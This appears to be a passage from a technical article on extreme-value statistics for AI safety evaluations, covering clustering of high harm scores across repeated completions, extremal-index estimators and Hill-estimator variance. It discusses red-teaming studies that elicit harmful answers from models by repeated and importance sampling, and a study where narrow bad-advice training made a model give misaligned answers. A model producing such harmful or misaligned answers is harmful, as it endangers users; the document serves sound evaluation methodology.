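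Neither θ̂ nor χ̂ is enough alone. Suppose evaluation C has the same 200 prompts and 100 completions each, with all 100 completions above u for one prompt and one exceedance for each of 100 other prompts. C has θ̂ = 101/200 = 0.51 and χ̂ = 0.50. Its χ̂ almost matches B's, but its θ̂ is 25 times as large. Removing the dominant prompt drops C's χ̂ to zero, while removing any one of B's four prompts leaves B's χ̂ unchanged. An analyst should look at the list of counts before relying on either summary, because the list shows this difference immediately.

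Both summaries depend only on whether each score is above u. They therefore stay the same if the same strictly increasing transformation, such as adding a constant, is applied to u and all the scores. An analyst can also use them to measure clustering in a bounded score, such as a toxicity probability, even though such a score is unsuitable for a Hill estimate. The only difficulty is ties at the maximum score, which no threshold can separate.

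### Plot concentration against the threshold

Estimates at one threshold can't show whether the clustering will persist at more extreme levels. It is useful to plot θ̂, χ̂ and the share of exceedances that come from the top one, five and ten prompts against k, or against the fraction of scores above u. The prompts should be ranked again at each threshold, because those with the most scores in the top 5% may not have the most in the top 0.1%.

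The running example is prompt-driven, so its χ stays at 0.25 as the threshold rises. For a completion-driven contrast, let Z have P(Z > z) = 1/z² for z ≥ 1, and let S be lognormal, with log S normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.5. A prompt with factor S exceeds a high level x with probability (S/x)², so

χ(x) ≈ E[S⁴] / (E[S²] · x²)

Since E[S²] = e^(2σ²) and E[S⁴] = e^(8σ²), this equals e^(4σ²) times the fraction of scores above x. With σ = 0.5 the factor is e, or about 2.7. At any high level x, after one exceedance, a second is 2.7 times as likely as usual, but the usual rate falls to zero as x rises, so χ does too.

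The table gives expected values for 1,000 prompts with 20 completions each, with independent scores for comparison.

| | Running example | Completion-driven example | Independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ at the top 1% | 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| χ at the top 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 |
| θ₂₀ at the top 1% | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| θ₂₀ at the top 0.1% | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Prompts behind the top 200 scores | 73 | 162 | 182 |
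| Share of the top 200 from ten prompts | 43% | 15% | 10% |

At the top 1%, the completion-driven data would show visible clustering, with two or more exceedances on about 29 prompts, compared with 17 under independence. But θ tends to 1 as the threshold rises, and at the top 0.1% the data would look almost independent. An analyst who measured θ at a moderate threshold and assumed it applied at higher ones would overstate the clustering there, although the same assumption would be correct in the running example.

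Real plots will be much harder to read than this table, because few exceedances remain at high thresholds. At the top 0.1%, only 20 of the 20,000 scores are left. In the running example, they would come from about seven prompts, so one unusual prompt could change χ̂ considerably. In the completion-driven example, most samples would contain no pair of exceedances from the same prompt, so χ̂ would be zero.

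Clustering can also persist well beyond the range of the data even when χ̂ declines, because χ may fall only as fast as the square root of the exceedance rate, as it does when Z has exponent 2 and S has exponent 3. With only seven or so prompts contributing at the highest thresholds, an analyst could hardly tell that decline from a constant. It seems safer to treat the data as prompt-driven unless χ̂ falls clearly and roughly in proportion to the fraction of scores above u.

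The shares from the top prompts also depend on r and k. A single prompt can supply at most r/k of the exceedances, which is 10% for r = 20 and k = 200, so a top-prompt share of 7% is large in that design but would be modest if r were 1,000. As k shrinks towards ten, the share from the top ten prompts rises to 100% in any dataset. The shuffling that gives a baseline for θ also gives one for these shares, and plotting the shuffled curve beside the real one removes most of the difficulty in interpreting them.

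### Evidence from repeated sampling

No published evaluation appears to report θ or χ for continuous risk scores. Angell and colleagues collected the closest large dataset, with 10,000 completions per request. They counted a completion as harmful if the judge scored it at least 0.75, and they compared repeated sampling with a single answer generated at temperature zero.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with any harmful answer in 10,000 |
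|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of contributing prompts depends on r, and the ranking of models can too. At small sample sizes, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but beyond 1,000 completions per request the order reversed.

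The share of requests with at least one harmful answer in R attempts is roughly the share whose elicitation probability is above 1/R, so comparing shares at different values of R shows how much the probabilities vary between requests. For three of the models, Angell and colleagues also counted the requests that produced harm within 100 attempts, using a subset of 100 requests. They found 11% for Llama-3.1-8B, 17% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for Phi-4. If the subset is representative, the probability for Llama-3.1-8B is above about 1 in 100 for 11% of the requests, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for another 63%, and lower for the remaining 26%. For Phi-4, the corresponding figures are 5%, 22% and 73%.

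Direct sampling can't measure the lowest probabilities, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They modified each model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the modified version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely it was under the original model. For two randomly chosen requests, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹² and 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for Phi-4, and at zero and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for Qwen2.5-7B. The exact value of 5 × 10⁻¹² deserves little weight because it is too small to confirm by direct sampling, but even without it the estimates span several orders of magnitude.

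These shares give an upper bound on θ. A request with elicitation probability p produces harm within 100 attempts with probability at most 100p. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 11% share therefore implies a mean p of at least 0.0011, or an average of at least 11 harmful completions per request in 10,000 attempts. Only 74% of the requests produced any, so the mean cluster size is at least 11/0.74, or about 15, and θ is at most 0.07. The same method gives mean cluster sizes of at least 27 for Qwen2.5-7B and 18 for Phi-4. These figures are subject to sampling error because they come from a subset of 100 requests.

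Clusters are large partly because r is large. If every request had the same probability of harm, Llama-3.1-8B's clusters would still hold 11 or more completions each after 10,000 attempts. The share of requests with no harmful completion is better evidence of concentration. Within 100 attempts, 11% of requests had at least one harmful completion. With equal probabilities, that would imply p of about 0.0012, and fewer than one request in 100,000 would have no harmful completion after 10,000 attempts, but 26% had none. For Phi-4, equal probabilities would leave under 1% of requests with no harmful completion, compared with the 73% observed.

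Errors by the judge could distort these counts. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and with 10,000 completions per request even a very low error rate matters. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless completion in 10,000, 63% of the requests that produced no harmful completions would appear to have produced at least one. These scattered errors add clusters of size one, which raise θ̂ and lower χ̂. The Olmo-3-7B result limits how large the problem can be. Even if all of that model's flagged requests were mistakes, the error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000 completions, and the same rate would wrongly flag at most 18% of the requests to any other model. The error rate may differ between models, though, since they phrase their refusals differently.

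### A model card that reports four flagged prompts

Published safety results seldom include the counts that θ and χ require. Kaur discusses one example, an evaluation in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 that sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts at temperature 1. Kaur reports that in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. For one of the four, the card notes that the model was disrupted in about half of its sampled responses.

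Four of the 328 prompts were flagged, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. This is informative about prompts, but users receive responses. Kaur points out that the rate per response can't be recovered, because the card gives the number of flagged prompts but not the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

The description is still enough to bound these quantities. If each flagged prompt had between one and five harmful responses, and "about half" of five means two or three, then the total is between 5 and 18 and the response rate is between 0.3% and 1.1%. The estimate of θ₅ is between 4/18 = 0.22 and 4/5 = 0.80, and χ̂ is between 0.10 and 0.92. Exact estimates would require the number of harmful responses for each of the four flagged prompts.

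Even the lowest χ̂ in that range is far above the response rate, so the harmful responses were probably clustered. But one pair or a few pairs among four prompts provide very little information about how strongly they were clustered. The prompt with harm in about half its responses shows that a single prompt can have a high elicitation probability when nearly all the others have probabilities too low to detect with five samples.

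Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the disclosures reported how outcomes depended on each other within groups of prompts. Kaur recommends that evaluators publish the unit of analysis, the number of generations per prompt and the intra-cluster correlation. For exceedances, that correlation is (χ − q)/(1 − q), where q is the overall exceedance rate, so it's almost equal to χ when exceedances are rare. Publishing the number of exceedances for each prompt would be better still, because readers could then calculate θ and χ and see whether one prompt produces most of the exceedances.

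### What harm labels show about continuous scores

A harm label records whether a score reached a fixed threshold. If a completion is labeled harmful when the judge's score is at least 0.75, the fraction of a prompt's completions labeled harmful estimates that prompt's p at that threshold. We can therefore estimate θ, χ and the top-prompt shares at that threshold from the labels alone.

They don't show whether the clustering continues above the threshold. In the running example, 1% of completions exceed the level u ≈ 14, and a prompt with factor S exceeds it with probability e^(−u/S). A second population could have prompts with exactly the same probabilities of exceeding u, but exceedances whose size doesn't depend on the prompt. The ratio of an exceedance to u would then follow a power law with exponent 2, whatever the prompt.

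The harm labels have the same distribution in both populations, with χ = 0.25 and θ₂₀ = 0.36. The pooled scores above u also have almost the same distribution, with γ = 0.5. But at 10u, χ is still 0.25 in the running example and only 0.0025 in the second population. An analyst can't tell the populations apart using only the labels, or using pooled scores without prompt names. The analyst needs to know how large each exceedance was and which prompt it came from.

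The two populations also differ in how similar in size the exceedances from one prompt are. In the running example, an exceedance from a prompt with factor S exceeds u by an exponentially distributed amount with mean S, so prompts with a large S tend to produce several large exceedances. In the second population, two exceedances from the same prompt are no more alike in size than two from different prompts. The variance of the Hill estimator depends on this within-prompt similarity, which can't be detected from the labels.

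For language models, harm labels may also not show how the most dangerous answers cluster. The labels often separate refusals from answers that comply, and prompts may differ much more in how often the model refuses than in how dangerous its answers are once it complies. The labels could then cluster strongly by prompt even if the most dangerous answers do not. If most prompts get some mildly harmful answers but only a few could lead to a severe one, the labels could instead cluster weakly while the severe answers cluster strongly.

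With a five-level judge, an evaluator can roughly check whether χ̂ falls as the threshold rises by calculating it for scores of at least 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and for scores of 1. No comparison is possible above the top level. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a benchmark with continuous scores for how specific and convincing a response is, and finer scores like these would allow more thresholds. Angell and colleagues' data could support the rough check for five models, since every completion already has a judge score and a request label, but the harm counts they report use only the 0.75 threshold.

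## Find clusters that carry no label

To count exceedances per prompt, an analyst has to know which prompt produced each score, and some records don't contain that information. A monitor that scores a deployed model's traffic produces one long log in time order. An agent, a model that completes a task through a sequence of many actions, produces a score at every step. A benchmark may include several paraphrases of one request, or many requests built from one template, with no column that groups them.

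If the scores are in a meaningful order, time-series estimators can recover θ from the positions of the exceedances. They assume that the scores' statistical behavior stays the same throughout the log and that dependence fades with distance. A long log of traffic from many users may roughly meet these assumptions. An agent's run often violates the second, because the same task affects every step, even steps as far apart as 5 and 500. If an evaluation contains many separately started runs, the run is itself a label, and the analyst should count exceedances per run as they would per prompt. The order within a run then shows only whether its extreme steps come in bursts.

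### Counting runs and blocks

In an invented log of 1,000 scores, k = 12 exceed u, at positions 101–103, 400–402, 407–409 and 900–902. Four separate events caused them, so the correct ratio of events to exceedances is 4/12 ≈ 0.33.

The runs estimator treats a cluster as finished once b − 1 scores in a row stay at or below u:

θ̂ = (exceedances followed by at least b − 1 scores at or below u) / k

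With b = 2, the estimate is 4/12 = 0.33. With b = 10, it drops to 3/12 = 0.25 because the four ordinary scores between positions 402 and 407 are too few to separate two of the clusters.

The disjoint blocks estimator cuts the log into consecutive blocks of b scores:

θ̂ = (blocks with at least one exceedance) / k

Blocks of ten give 5/12 = 0.42, because block boundaries after positions 400 and 900 each cut a cluster in two. The sliding version avoids dependence on where the blocks start. It moves a window of length b along the log one position at a time:

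θ̂ = (windows with at least one exceedance) / (b · k)

Here 43 of the 991 windows contain an exceedance, so θ̂ = 43/120 = 0.36. Drees and Neblung (2020) analyse all three estimators together in *Asymptotics for sliding blocks estimators of rare events*.

They all count a block or window once even if it contains two separate clusters. Robert, Segers and Ferro (2008), in *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index*, use a logarithm to allow for this. By the definition of θ, a block that averages τ exceedances has none with probability of about e^(−θτ). Solving for θ gives

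θ̂ = −log(fraction of blocks with no exceedance) / (average number of exceedances per block)

For blocks of ten in the invented log, the estimate is −log(0.95)/0.12 = 0.43. The fraction of blocks without an exceedance can be computed from disjoint blocks or sliding windows. The formula fails if every block contains an exceedance, because the fraction is then zero and its logarithm is infinite.

All of these methods require both a threshold and a length b. A small b splits clusters, and a large b can merge them.

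### Gaps between exceedances and block maxima

The intervals estimator, which Ferro and Segers introduced in 2003, needs only a threshold u. It takes the gaps T₁, …, T_(k−1) between the positions of successive exceedances and multiplies each by q, the fraction of scores above u. At a high threshold, the rescaled gaps inside clusters are almost zero. A fraction θ of the gaps lie between clusters, and these are approximately exponential with mean 1/θ after rescaling. Taken together, the rescaled gaps therefore have mean θ · (1/θ) = 1 and mean square θ · (2/θ²) = 2/θ, so θ is twice the squared mean divided by the mean square.

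Gaps are whole numbers, so the estimator includes a small correction:

θ̂ = 2 · [Σ(T_i − 1)]² / [(k − 1) · Σ(T_i − 1)(T_i − 2)]

The estimate is capped at 1, and if no gap exceeds 2, the formula uses T_i without the subtractions. In the invented log, eight of the eleven gaps equal 1 and the others are 297, 5 and 491, which gives an estimate of 0.35.

Süveges's K-gaps method treats gaps of up to K positions as lying inside a cluster. It shortens every gap by K, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by q. Let A be the sum of the results, G₀ the number that are zero, and G₁ the number that are positive. A zero has probability 1 − θ. A positive value s has density θ · θe^(−θs), because the gap is between clusters with probability θ and then has an exponential length. The likelihood is therefore

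(1 − θ)^(G₀) · θ^(2G₁) · e^(−θA)

Its maximum is at the smaller root of Aθ² − (A + G₀ + 2G₁)θ + 2G₁ = 0. For the invented log, K = 1 gives θ = 0.29 and K = 5 gives θ = 0.20. The whole difference comes from the gap of 5 between positions 402 and 407.

Northrop's estimator of 2015 needs a block length but no threshold. Let M_i be the highest score in block i, and F̂(M_i) the fraction of all scores at or below it. Then

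θ̂ = 1 / average of [−b · log F̂(M_i)]

Berghaus and Bücher also study a simpler variant with b · (1 − F̂(M_i)) in the brackets, and prove that the two estimators have the same limiting distribution. If a fraction x/b of scores exceed some level, a block contains x exceedances on average, so its maximum stays below that level with probability about e^(−θx). The variant works because this makes b · (1 − F(M_i)), where F is the true distribution function, approximately exponential with mean 1/θ.

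The method uses the maximum of every block, so the blocks must be long enough for even the lowest maximum to count as extreme. Replacing the unknown F with the observed ranks also changes the estimator's variance, even in very large samples, so an error formula that treats F as known would be wrong.

### A moving maximum with θ = 1/3

Let Z₁, Z₂, … be independent draws from one continuous distribution, and let

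X_t = max(Z_t, Z_(t+1), Z_(t+2))

A single large Z makes three consecutive X values large. Let ε be the probability that Z exceeds u. Then X exceeds u with probability 1 − (1 − ε)³, or about 3ε. The maximum of n consecutive X values is at most u exactly when all n + 2 draws of Z behind them are at most u, which has probability (1 − ε)^(n+2), or about e^(−nε). The expected number of exceedances is τ = 3nε, so e^(−nε) = e^(−τ/3) and θ = 1/3.

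This process is simple enough that we can calculate what each estimator would return with unlimited data. The table uses ε = 0.001, so about 0.3% of scores exceed u. The setting is b for the runs and block methods and K for K-gaps.

| Estimator | Setting 10 | Setting 100 | Setting 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.330 | 0.302 | 0.123 |
| Blocks, disjoint or sliding | 0.398 | 0.324 | 0.211 |
| Blocks with the logarithm | 0.401 | 0.341 | 0.335 |
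| Northrop's block maxima | 0.400 | 0.340 | 0.334 |
| Block maxima without the logarithm | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.335 |
| K-gaps | 0.331 | 0.314 | 0.172 |
| Intervals (no setting) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Short blocks give estimates that are too high because their edges cut clusters. At a setting of 1,000, a window contains three exceedances on average, so the runs, plain blocks and K-gaps methods merge separate clusters and their estimates fall well below 1/3. The block-maxima methods and the logarithm avoid that error, but a log of 10,000 scores contains only ten blocks of 1,000, so the estimate would be very noisy.

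The example makes the runs and K-gaps methods with short settings look better than they should, because its clusters never contain a pause. An agent might take several harmless steps between one dangerous tool call and the next, and a setting of 2 would then count each of three such calls as a separate cluster.

Robert and colleagues compared disjoint and sliding blocks, both with the logarithm, on 10,000 simulated sequences of 10,000 observations. Each value in a sequence was the larger of a fresh draw and a fixed fraction of the previous value. They used θ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with block lengths from 25 to 400. Sliding blocks always had the lower standard error in these simulations. For θ = 0.5, blocks of 100 and an average of one exceedance per block, their variance formulas give standard errors of 0.059 for sliding blocks and 0.063 for disjoint blocks.

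The estimates tended to be too high, and the bias was smallest at intermediate block lengths. Confidence intervals from the normal approximation had poor coverage, especially for short blocks. The advantage of sliding blocks was less clear in a second process, a standard model of financial volatility. Berghaus and Bücher found in their own simulations that the sliding version of the maxima-based estimator outperformed other blocks estimators and was competitive with the runs and gap-based methods.

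The choice of method can matter much more than the choice of blocks. Robert and colleagues also estimated θ for large daily losses on the FTSE 100 share index between 1968 and 2001. Their sliding-blocks estimates settled near 1/3, and the intervals estimator was consistent with that value. An earlier analysis of the same series used an estimator based on two thresholds and gave values about twice as high. The estimated mean cluster size was therefore about three days with the first two methods and about one and a half days with the two-threshold method.

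### Why theorems disagree about sliding blocks

Robert and colleagues proved that the sliding blocks estimator has a smaller variance than the disjoint blocks estimator in large samples. Drees and Neblung later proved that the disjoint blocks, sliding blocks and runs estimators have the same limiting distribution. In *Estimation of cluster functionals for regularly varying time series*, Cissokho and Kulik (2020) found equal variances for a much wider class of cluster statistics and traced the apparent contradiction to the choice of threshold.

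Robert and colleagues raise the threshold and the block length together, so that the average number of clusters per block, a, stays fixed. The later theorems use higher thresholds, for which a tends to zero. The variance formulas of Robert and colleagues, rearranged, show what this changes. Let C be the expected number of clusters in the data and v the variance of the cluster size divided by its squared mean. Then

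variance of θ̂ / θ² ≈ [v + g(a)] / C

where g(a) = (e^a − 1 − a)/a for disjoint blocks and g(a) = 2(e^a − 1 − a − a²/2)/a² for sliding ones. For small a these are close to a/2 and a/3, so both disappear as a tends to zero. What remains is v/C, which is also the value in Drees and Neblung's theorem.

In the simulated process with θ = 0.5, v is 0.5:

| Clusters per block, a | v + g(a), disjoint | v + g(a), sliding | Reduction in variance |
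|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.218 | 0.937 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.797 | 0.690 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.552 | 0.534 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.3% |

The theorems are therefore consistent where their conditions overlap. Sliding blocks help when many blocks contain a cluster, but make almost no difference when few do. Drees and Neblung also show that, under mild conditions, a sliding statistic never has a larger limiting variance than its disjoint counterpart. Sliding blocks are the better default for ordered data, but they can't make up for having too few clusters. With C = 10, even the last row gives a relative standard error of about 22%.

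### Shuffling the rows hides the clusters

Every estimator above depends on the order of the rows. Shuffling the moving-maximum data scatters the three exceedances from each large Z across the log. At the same threshold, the runs estimate rises from 0.33 to 0.97 and the blocks estimate from 0.40 to 0.99, both with b = 10, and the intervals estimate rises from 0.33 to 1. An analyst who saw only the shuffled file would conclude that the extremes were independent.

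Shuffling the scores doesn't change the Hill estimate, because the estimator sorts them anyway. Its true variance, meaning its variance over repeated collections of data, can't change either. In the moving maximum, each large Z appears three times among the exceedances. Shuffling moves these copies apart, but 300 exceedances still contain only about 100 different values.

The same thing happens to repeated completions. If evaluation B's file lists the rows prompt by prompt, each block of 100 holds one prompt's completions, and the blocks reproduce the evaluation's θ̂ of 0.02. After the rows are shuffled, blocks of 100 give about 0.63, the value for independent scores, and blocks of ten give about 0.96. Shuffling doesn't change how much the four contributing prompts influence the Hill estimate.

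An evaluation can scramble the order of its rows even if nobody shuffles them. Software that sends requests in parallel may write each row when its answer arrives. If it requests one completion of each of the m prompts before requesting a second of any, successive completions of the same prompt are m rows apart, and a shorter window will miss the connection between them. A server that handles twenty conversations at once mixes their messages in its log, so the analyst should separate the conversations before using an order-based estimator.

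Sorting causes the opposite error. If the file lists scores from highest to lowest, all k exceedances are adjacent, so the runs estimate is 1/k regardless of the true dependence.

An order-based estimate near 1 is evidence of independence only if the row order reflects how the scores were produced. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by storing a timestamp and the prompt, conversation and run identifiers with every score. With those identifiers, they can count exceedances by group, which is simpler and doesn't depend on row order.

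### Paraphrases and templates form nested clusters

Many benchmarks have several levels of grouping. An author writes a template, fills it in to make requests, and paraphrases each request, and the model then answers each paraphrase several times. Extending the earlier model, we can write a score as

X = A · B · Z

where A is a factor for the request, B a factor for the paraphrase, and Z a fresh draw for the completion. Two completions of one paraphrase share A and B. Two completions of different paraphrases share only A, but that is enough to make them dependent. An analyst who groups by paraphrase leaves out the dependence that comes from A.

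The rule is to group scores at the highest level whose units were drawn independently from the population of interest. If the evaluators sampled requests at random and then paraphrased them, they should group by request. If they sampled templates at random and wrote ten requests from each, they should group by template. If they chose five templates without sampling them at random, they can group by request, but the result applies only to those five templates. To generalise to other templates, they would have to treat the five as a random sample, and five units provide very little information about a tail.

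Suppose a benchmark has 40 templates, ten paraphrases of each and 20 completions per paraphrase, or 8,000 scores in total. Of these, 120 exceed u, five from each of 24 paraphrases. The 24 paraphrases belong to three templates, eight from each. Grouping by paraphrase gives θ̂ = 24/120 = 0.20, while grouping by template gives θ̂ = 3/120 = 0.025. Grouping by paraphrase therefore counts three sources of extreme scores as 24.

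The analyst can measure how much dependence crosses from one paraphrase to another. Let N_ij be the number of exceedances for paraphrase j of template i, with a paraphrases per template (here a is no longer clusters per block) and r completions per paraphrase. The probability that a completion of a different paraphrase from the same template also exceeds u is estimated by

χ̂_across = Σ_i [ (Σ_j N_ij)² − Σ_j N_ij² ] / [ r · (a − 1) · k ]

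In this benchmark χ̂_across is 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary χ̂, which uses two completions of the same paraphrase. The overall exceedance rate is 0.015, so almost all the clustering comes from the templates. If χ̂_across had been close to 0.015, grouping by paraphrase might have been enough, although three contributing templates are too few to be sure.

Angell and colleagues have a paraphrase set of this type, with 309 queries and 25 paraphrases of each, or 7,725 prompts. To test a forecast on such a set, evaluators have to divide it into an evaluation part and a deployment part. If they assign each prompt to either part at random with equal probability, the chance that all 25 versions of a query land in the same part is about 6 in 100 million. Practically every query would appear in both parts, so the test would show only how well the forecast works for new wordings of familiar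 requests. To test it on new requests, they would have to assign all the versions of a query to the same part.

Counting units correctly can shrink a dataset considerably. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. A judge model marked 27.7% of 2,100 answers as misaligned. Nadaf uses the prompt as the unit of inference, which gives 83 units. For each of three training runs, the study drew 50 answers to each of eight standard questions and four to each question in a wider set. These numbers add up to 2,100 if the wider set has 75 questions, in which case the eight standard questions supply 57% of the answers.

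Nadaf reports a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. The usual formula for 2,100 independent answers would give 25.8% to 29.6%, which is less than a third as wide. As with Miller's averages, this ratio of widths doesn't apply to a Hill estimate.

The number of independent units matters even when no misaligned answers are found. After an intervention during training, Nadaf found none for any of the 83 prompts. If the 2,100 answers were independent, the 95% upper limit on the misalignment rate would be 0.14%. If the prompts are the units instead, the upper limit is about 3.5% of prompts producing a misaligned answer under the same sampling, and even that assumes the prompts are a random sample. The answers are also grouped by training run, across prompts, so a claim about the effect of this training in general rests on three runs, however many prompts each model answers.

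If a benchmark doesn't record which prompts share a template or an original request, the analyst has to reconstruct the groups from the text, for example by looking for repeated wording. When it's unclear whether two prompts are related, the analyst should keep them in the same group. Splitting a group that belongs together omits positive covariances and makes the estimated variance too small. Merging two independent groups leaves fewer units and makes the estimated variance noisier, but doesn't bias it much if many groups remain.

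## Find the true variance of the Hill estimator

An analyst who knows which scores belong together can correct the Hill estimator's variance. Under fairly general conditions, the true variance is γ²D/k, not the γ²/k given by the usual formula. The variance inflation factor D is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen exceedance belongs to. In an evaluation with r completions per prompt, D = 1 + (r − 1)χ.

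### What survives dependence

For many kinds of dependent data, the Hill estimator is still consistent, meaning that it converges to γ as the sample size and k grow. Its error, multiplied by √k, still converges to a normal distribution, but dependence changes the variance of that distribution.

The Hill estimator is consistent under weaker conditions than asymptotic normality requires, but consistency alone doesn't provide an error bar. Resnick and Stărică (1998), in *Tail index estimation for dependent data*, proved consistency for several classes of heavy-tailed time series. For some, such as moving averages, where each value is a weighted sum of past shocks, they approximated the series by one in which values more than m steps apart are independent. That approximation fails for ARCH models of financial volatility, so there they checked directly that joint exceedances are rare enough. In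 one simulated series of 5,000 values with a true α of 0.5, most of their estimates of α lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

Proofs of normality usually assume a mixing condition, which states precisely how dependence fades as observations get further apart in time. Strong mixing means that any past event and any future event are nearly independent once the gap between them is long enough. β-mixing is a stronger condition, under which knowing the entire past barely changes the probabilities of events beyond a long gap.

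Around 1990, Rootzén, Leadbetter and de Haan proved in an unpublished manuscript that the Hill estimator is asymptotically normal under weak conditions that include strong mixing. Drees recounts that Hsing (1991) proved this independently at about the same time, under comparable assumptions, in *On Tail Index Estimation Using Dependent Data*. Hsing first derived general results, then worked out the case of stationary series that satisfy a mixing condition, using a finite moving average as an example.

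In 2000, Drees proved a theorem covering a general class of tail estimators for β-mixing series. Chavez-Demoulin and Guillou (2017), in *Risk measure estimation for β-mixing time series and applications*, set out its conditions for the Hill estimator. The series must divide into blocks long enough for the dependence to fade but short compared with √k. Within a block, the covariance between the numbers of scores above two high thresholds must approach a limit as the thresholds rise, and the number of scores between two nearby thresholds must not vary too much. The theorem allows for a bias when the tail approaches a power law slowly. This bias has the same formula as for independent data, so dependence affects only the variance.

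Mixing can fail, or be hard to verify, for series with long memory. In *On tail index estimation for dependent, heterogeneous data*, Jonathan Hill (2005, not the Hill who invented the estimator) therefore restricts only the extremes. Roughly, a recent stretch of some underlying mixing process must be enough to predict whether a score exceeds a high level, with an error that shrinks quickly as the stretch gets longer. He calls this property extremal near-epoch dependence, and many long-memory models have it. His normality theorem also requires the tail to settle into a power law fast enough and the variance not to collapse to zero.

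Kulik, Soulier and Wintenberger (2015), in *The tail empirical process of regularly varying functions*, simplify the conditions for series driven by a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Their main requirement is that the chain tends to fall back from extreme states by at least a fixed proportion at each step. They also give a counterexample in which the chain returns too slowly, so the number of exceedances has a limit that isn't normal and its error shrinks at a different rate. Kulik and Soulier's 2020 book gives a modern treatment of the whole subject, according to Bladt, Glargaard and Henningsen (2025), in *Conditional Extreme Value Estimation for Dependent Time Series*.

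Many of these theorems share an anti-clustering condition, which Kulik and colleagues trace to a 1992 paper by Smith. The condition requires that, given an exceedance, the expected number of further exceedances at least m steps later in the same block shrinks to zero as m grows. Cissokho and Kulik note that a version of this condition makes the sum that defines D finite. The Hill estimator needs slightly more because the logarithm is unbounded, so *Cluster based inference for extremes of time series* (2021) adds moment conditions.

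Evaluations with repeated sampling need much less of this theory. Mixing fails within a prompt, but the prompts are independent, so we can add up each prompt's contribution to the estimate and apply a central limit theorem for independent terms. This requires a power-law tail, a suitable k, a fixed r, and a growing number of prompts with exceedances.

### The variance, step by step

We start by writing the estimator as an average over exceedances, as in *Change-point tests for the tail parameter* (2020), and subtracting γ:

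γ̂ − γ = (1/k) · Σ W_i

Here W_i is log(X_i/u) − γ if X_i exceeds u, and zero otherwise.

In practice u is one of the scores, so it varies from sample to sample. Kulik and colleagues show that a random threshold generally adds a term to the limit. For the Hill estimator, subtracting γ from each log ratio already accounts for this term. If u rises by a small proportion δ, each of the k log ratios falls by about δ, which lowers the sum of these differences by about kδ. About kδ/γ scores also stop being exceedances. Their log ratios were close to zero, so each contributed about −γ to the sum, and losing them raises it by about kδ. The two changes cancel, so we can treat u as fixed.

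Let q be the probability that a score exceeds u. Each W_i has mean zero and variance qγ², because a log ratio above the threshold is exponential with variance γ². The n variances add up to nqγ², or kγ². Dividing by k² gives the usual γ²/k.

Dependence adds covariance terms to the variance. For two scores X_0 and X_j that are j steps apart, the product W_0 · W_j is nonzero only if both scores exceed u. When they do, let M be the smaller of their log ratios and M + G the larger.

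At high levels, the probability that both scores exceed a level falls with the same power of the level as the probability that one does. M is therefore exponential with mean γ, just like the log ratio of a single exceedance, and it is independent of the gap G. This gives

E[(M − γ)(M + G − γ)] = E[(M − γ)²] + E[M − γ] · E[G] = γ² + 0

The covariance of W_0 and W_j is then γ² times the probability that both scores exceed u. This is qγ²χ_j, where χ_j is the limiting probability that X_j exceeds u given that X_0 does.

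A long series has about n pairs at each lag j, and each pair's covariance enters the variance of the sum twice. Adding everything up and dividing by k² gives

Var(γ̂) ≈ (γ²/k) · (1 + 2χ_1 + 2χ_2 + …) = γ²D/k

D is the mean size of the cluster around a randomly chosen exceedance. The 1 in D counts that exceedance itself, and the other terms add the expected number of related exceedances before and after it.

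A large cluster is more likely to be chosen, in proportion to its size N, so this mean is

D = E[N²] / E[N]

Suppose clusters of sizes 1, 1 and 4 are typical. The mean cluster size is 6/3 = 2, but four of the six exceedances belong to the cluster of four, so D = (1 + 1 + 16)/6 = 3.

Buriticá and Wintenberger (2022), in *On the asymptotics of extremal ℓp−blocks cluster inference*, express the variance in terms of whole clusters. Each cluster contributes the sum of its log ratios divided by γ, minus its number of exceedances, and D is the mean square of that contribution on a suitable scale. In the theorem for β-mixing series, D is the limit of the ratio of the variance to the mean of the number of exceedances in a block. This follows from the variance formula in Chavez-Demoulin and Guillou if joint exceedances obey the power law used above. For independent scores, the ratio is close to 1.

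### When the counts are enough

The formula for D contains only the numbers of exceedances. Their sizes drop out because joint exceedances become rarer at the same rate as single ones, which holds only if χ is stable above the threshold.

The running example and the second population with the same harm labels both have χ = 0.25 at the threshold u, which would give D = 5.75 for r = 20. That value is correct only for the running example. In the second population, the size of an exceedance doesn't depend on the prompt, so two log ratios from one prompt are independent, the average of (M − γ)(M + G − γ) is zero, and D is 1. Using 5.75 there would make the standard error 2.4 times its correct value.

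Let p be a prompt's probability of exceeding u and μ the mean log ratio of its exceedances. Two completions of the same prompt contribute a covariance of exactly E[p²(μ − γ)²]. This can't be negative, and it is zero when every prompt that can exceed u has the same mean log ratio. In the running example, the variation in μ between prompts makes the covariance γ² · E[p²], as the general argument predicts.

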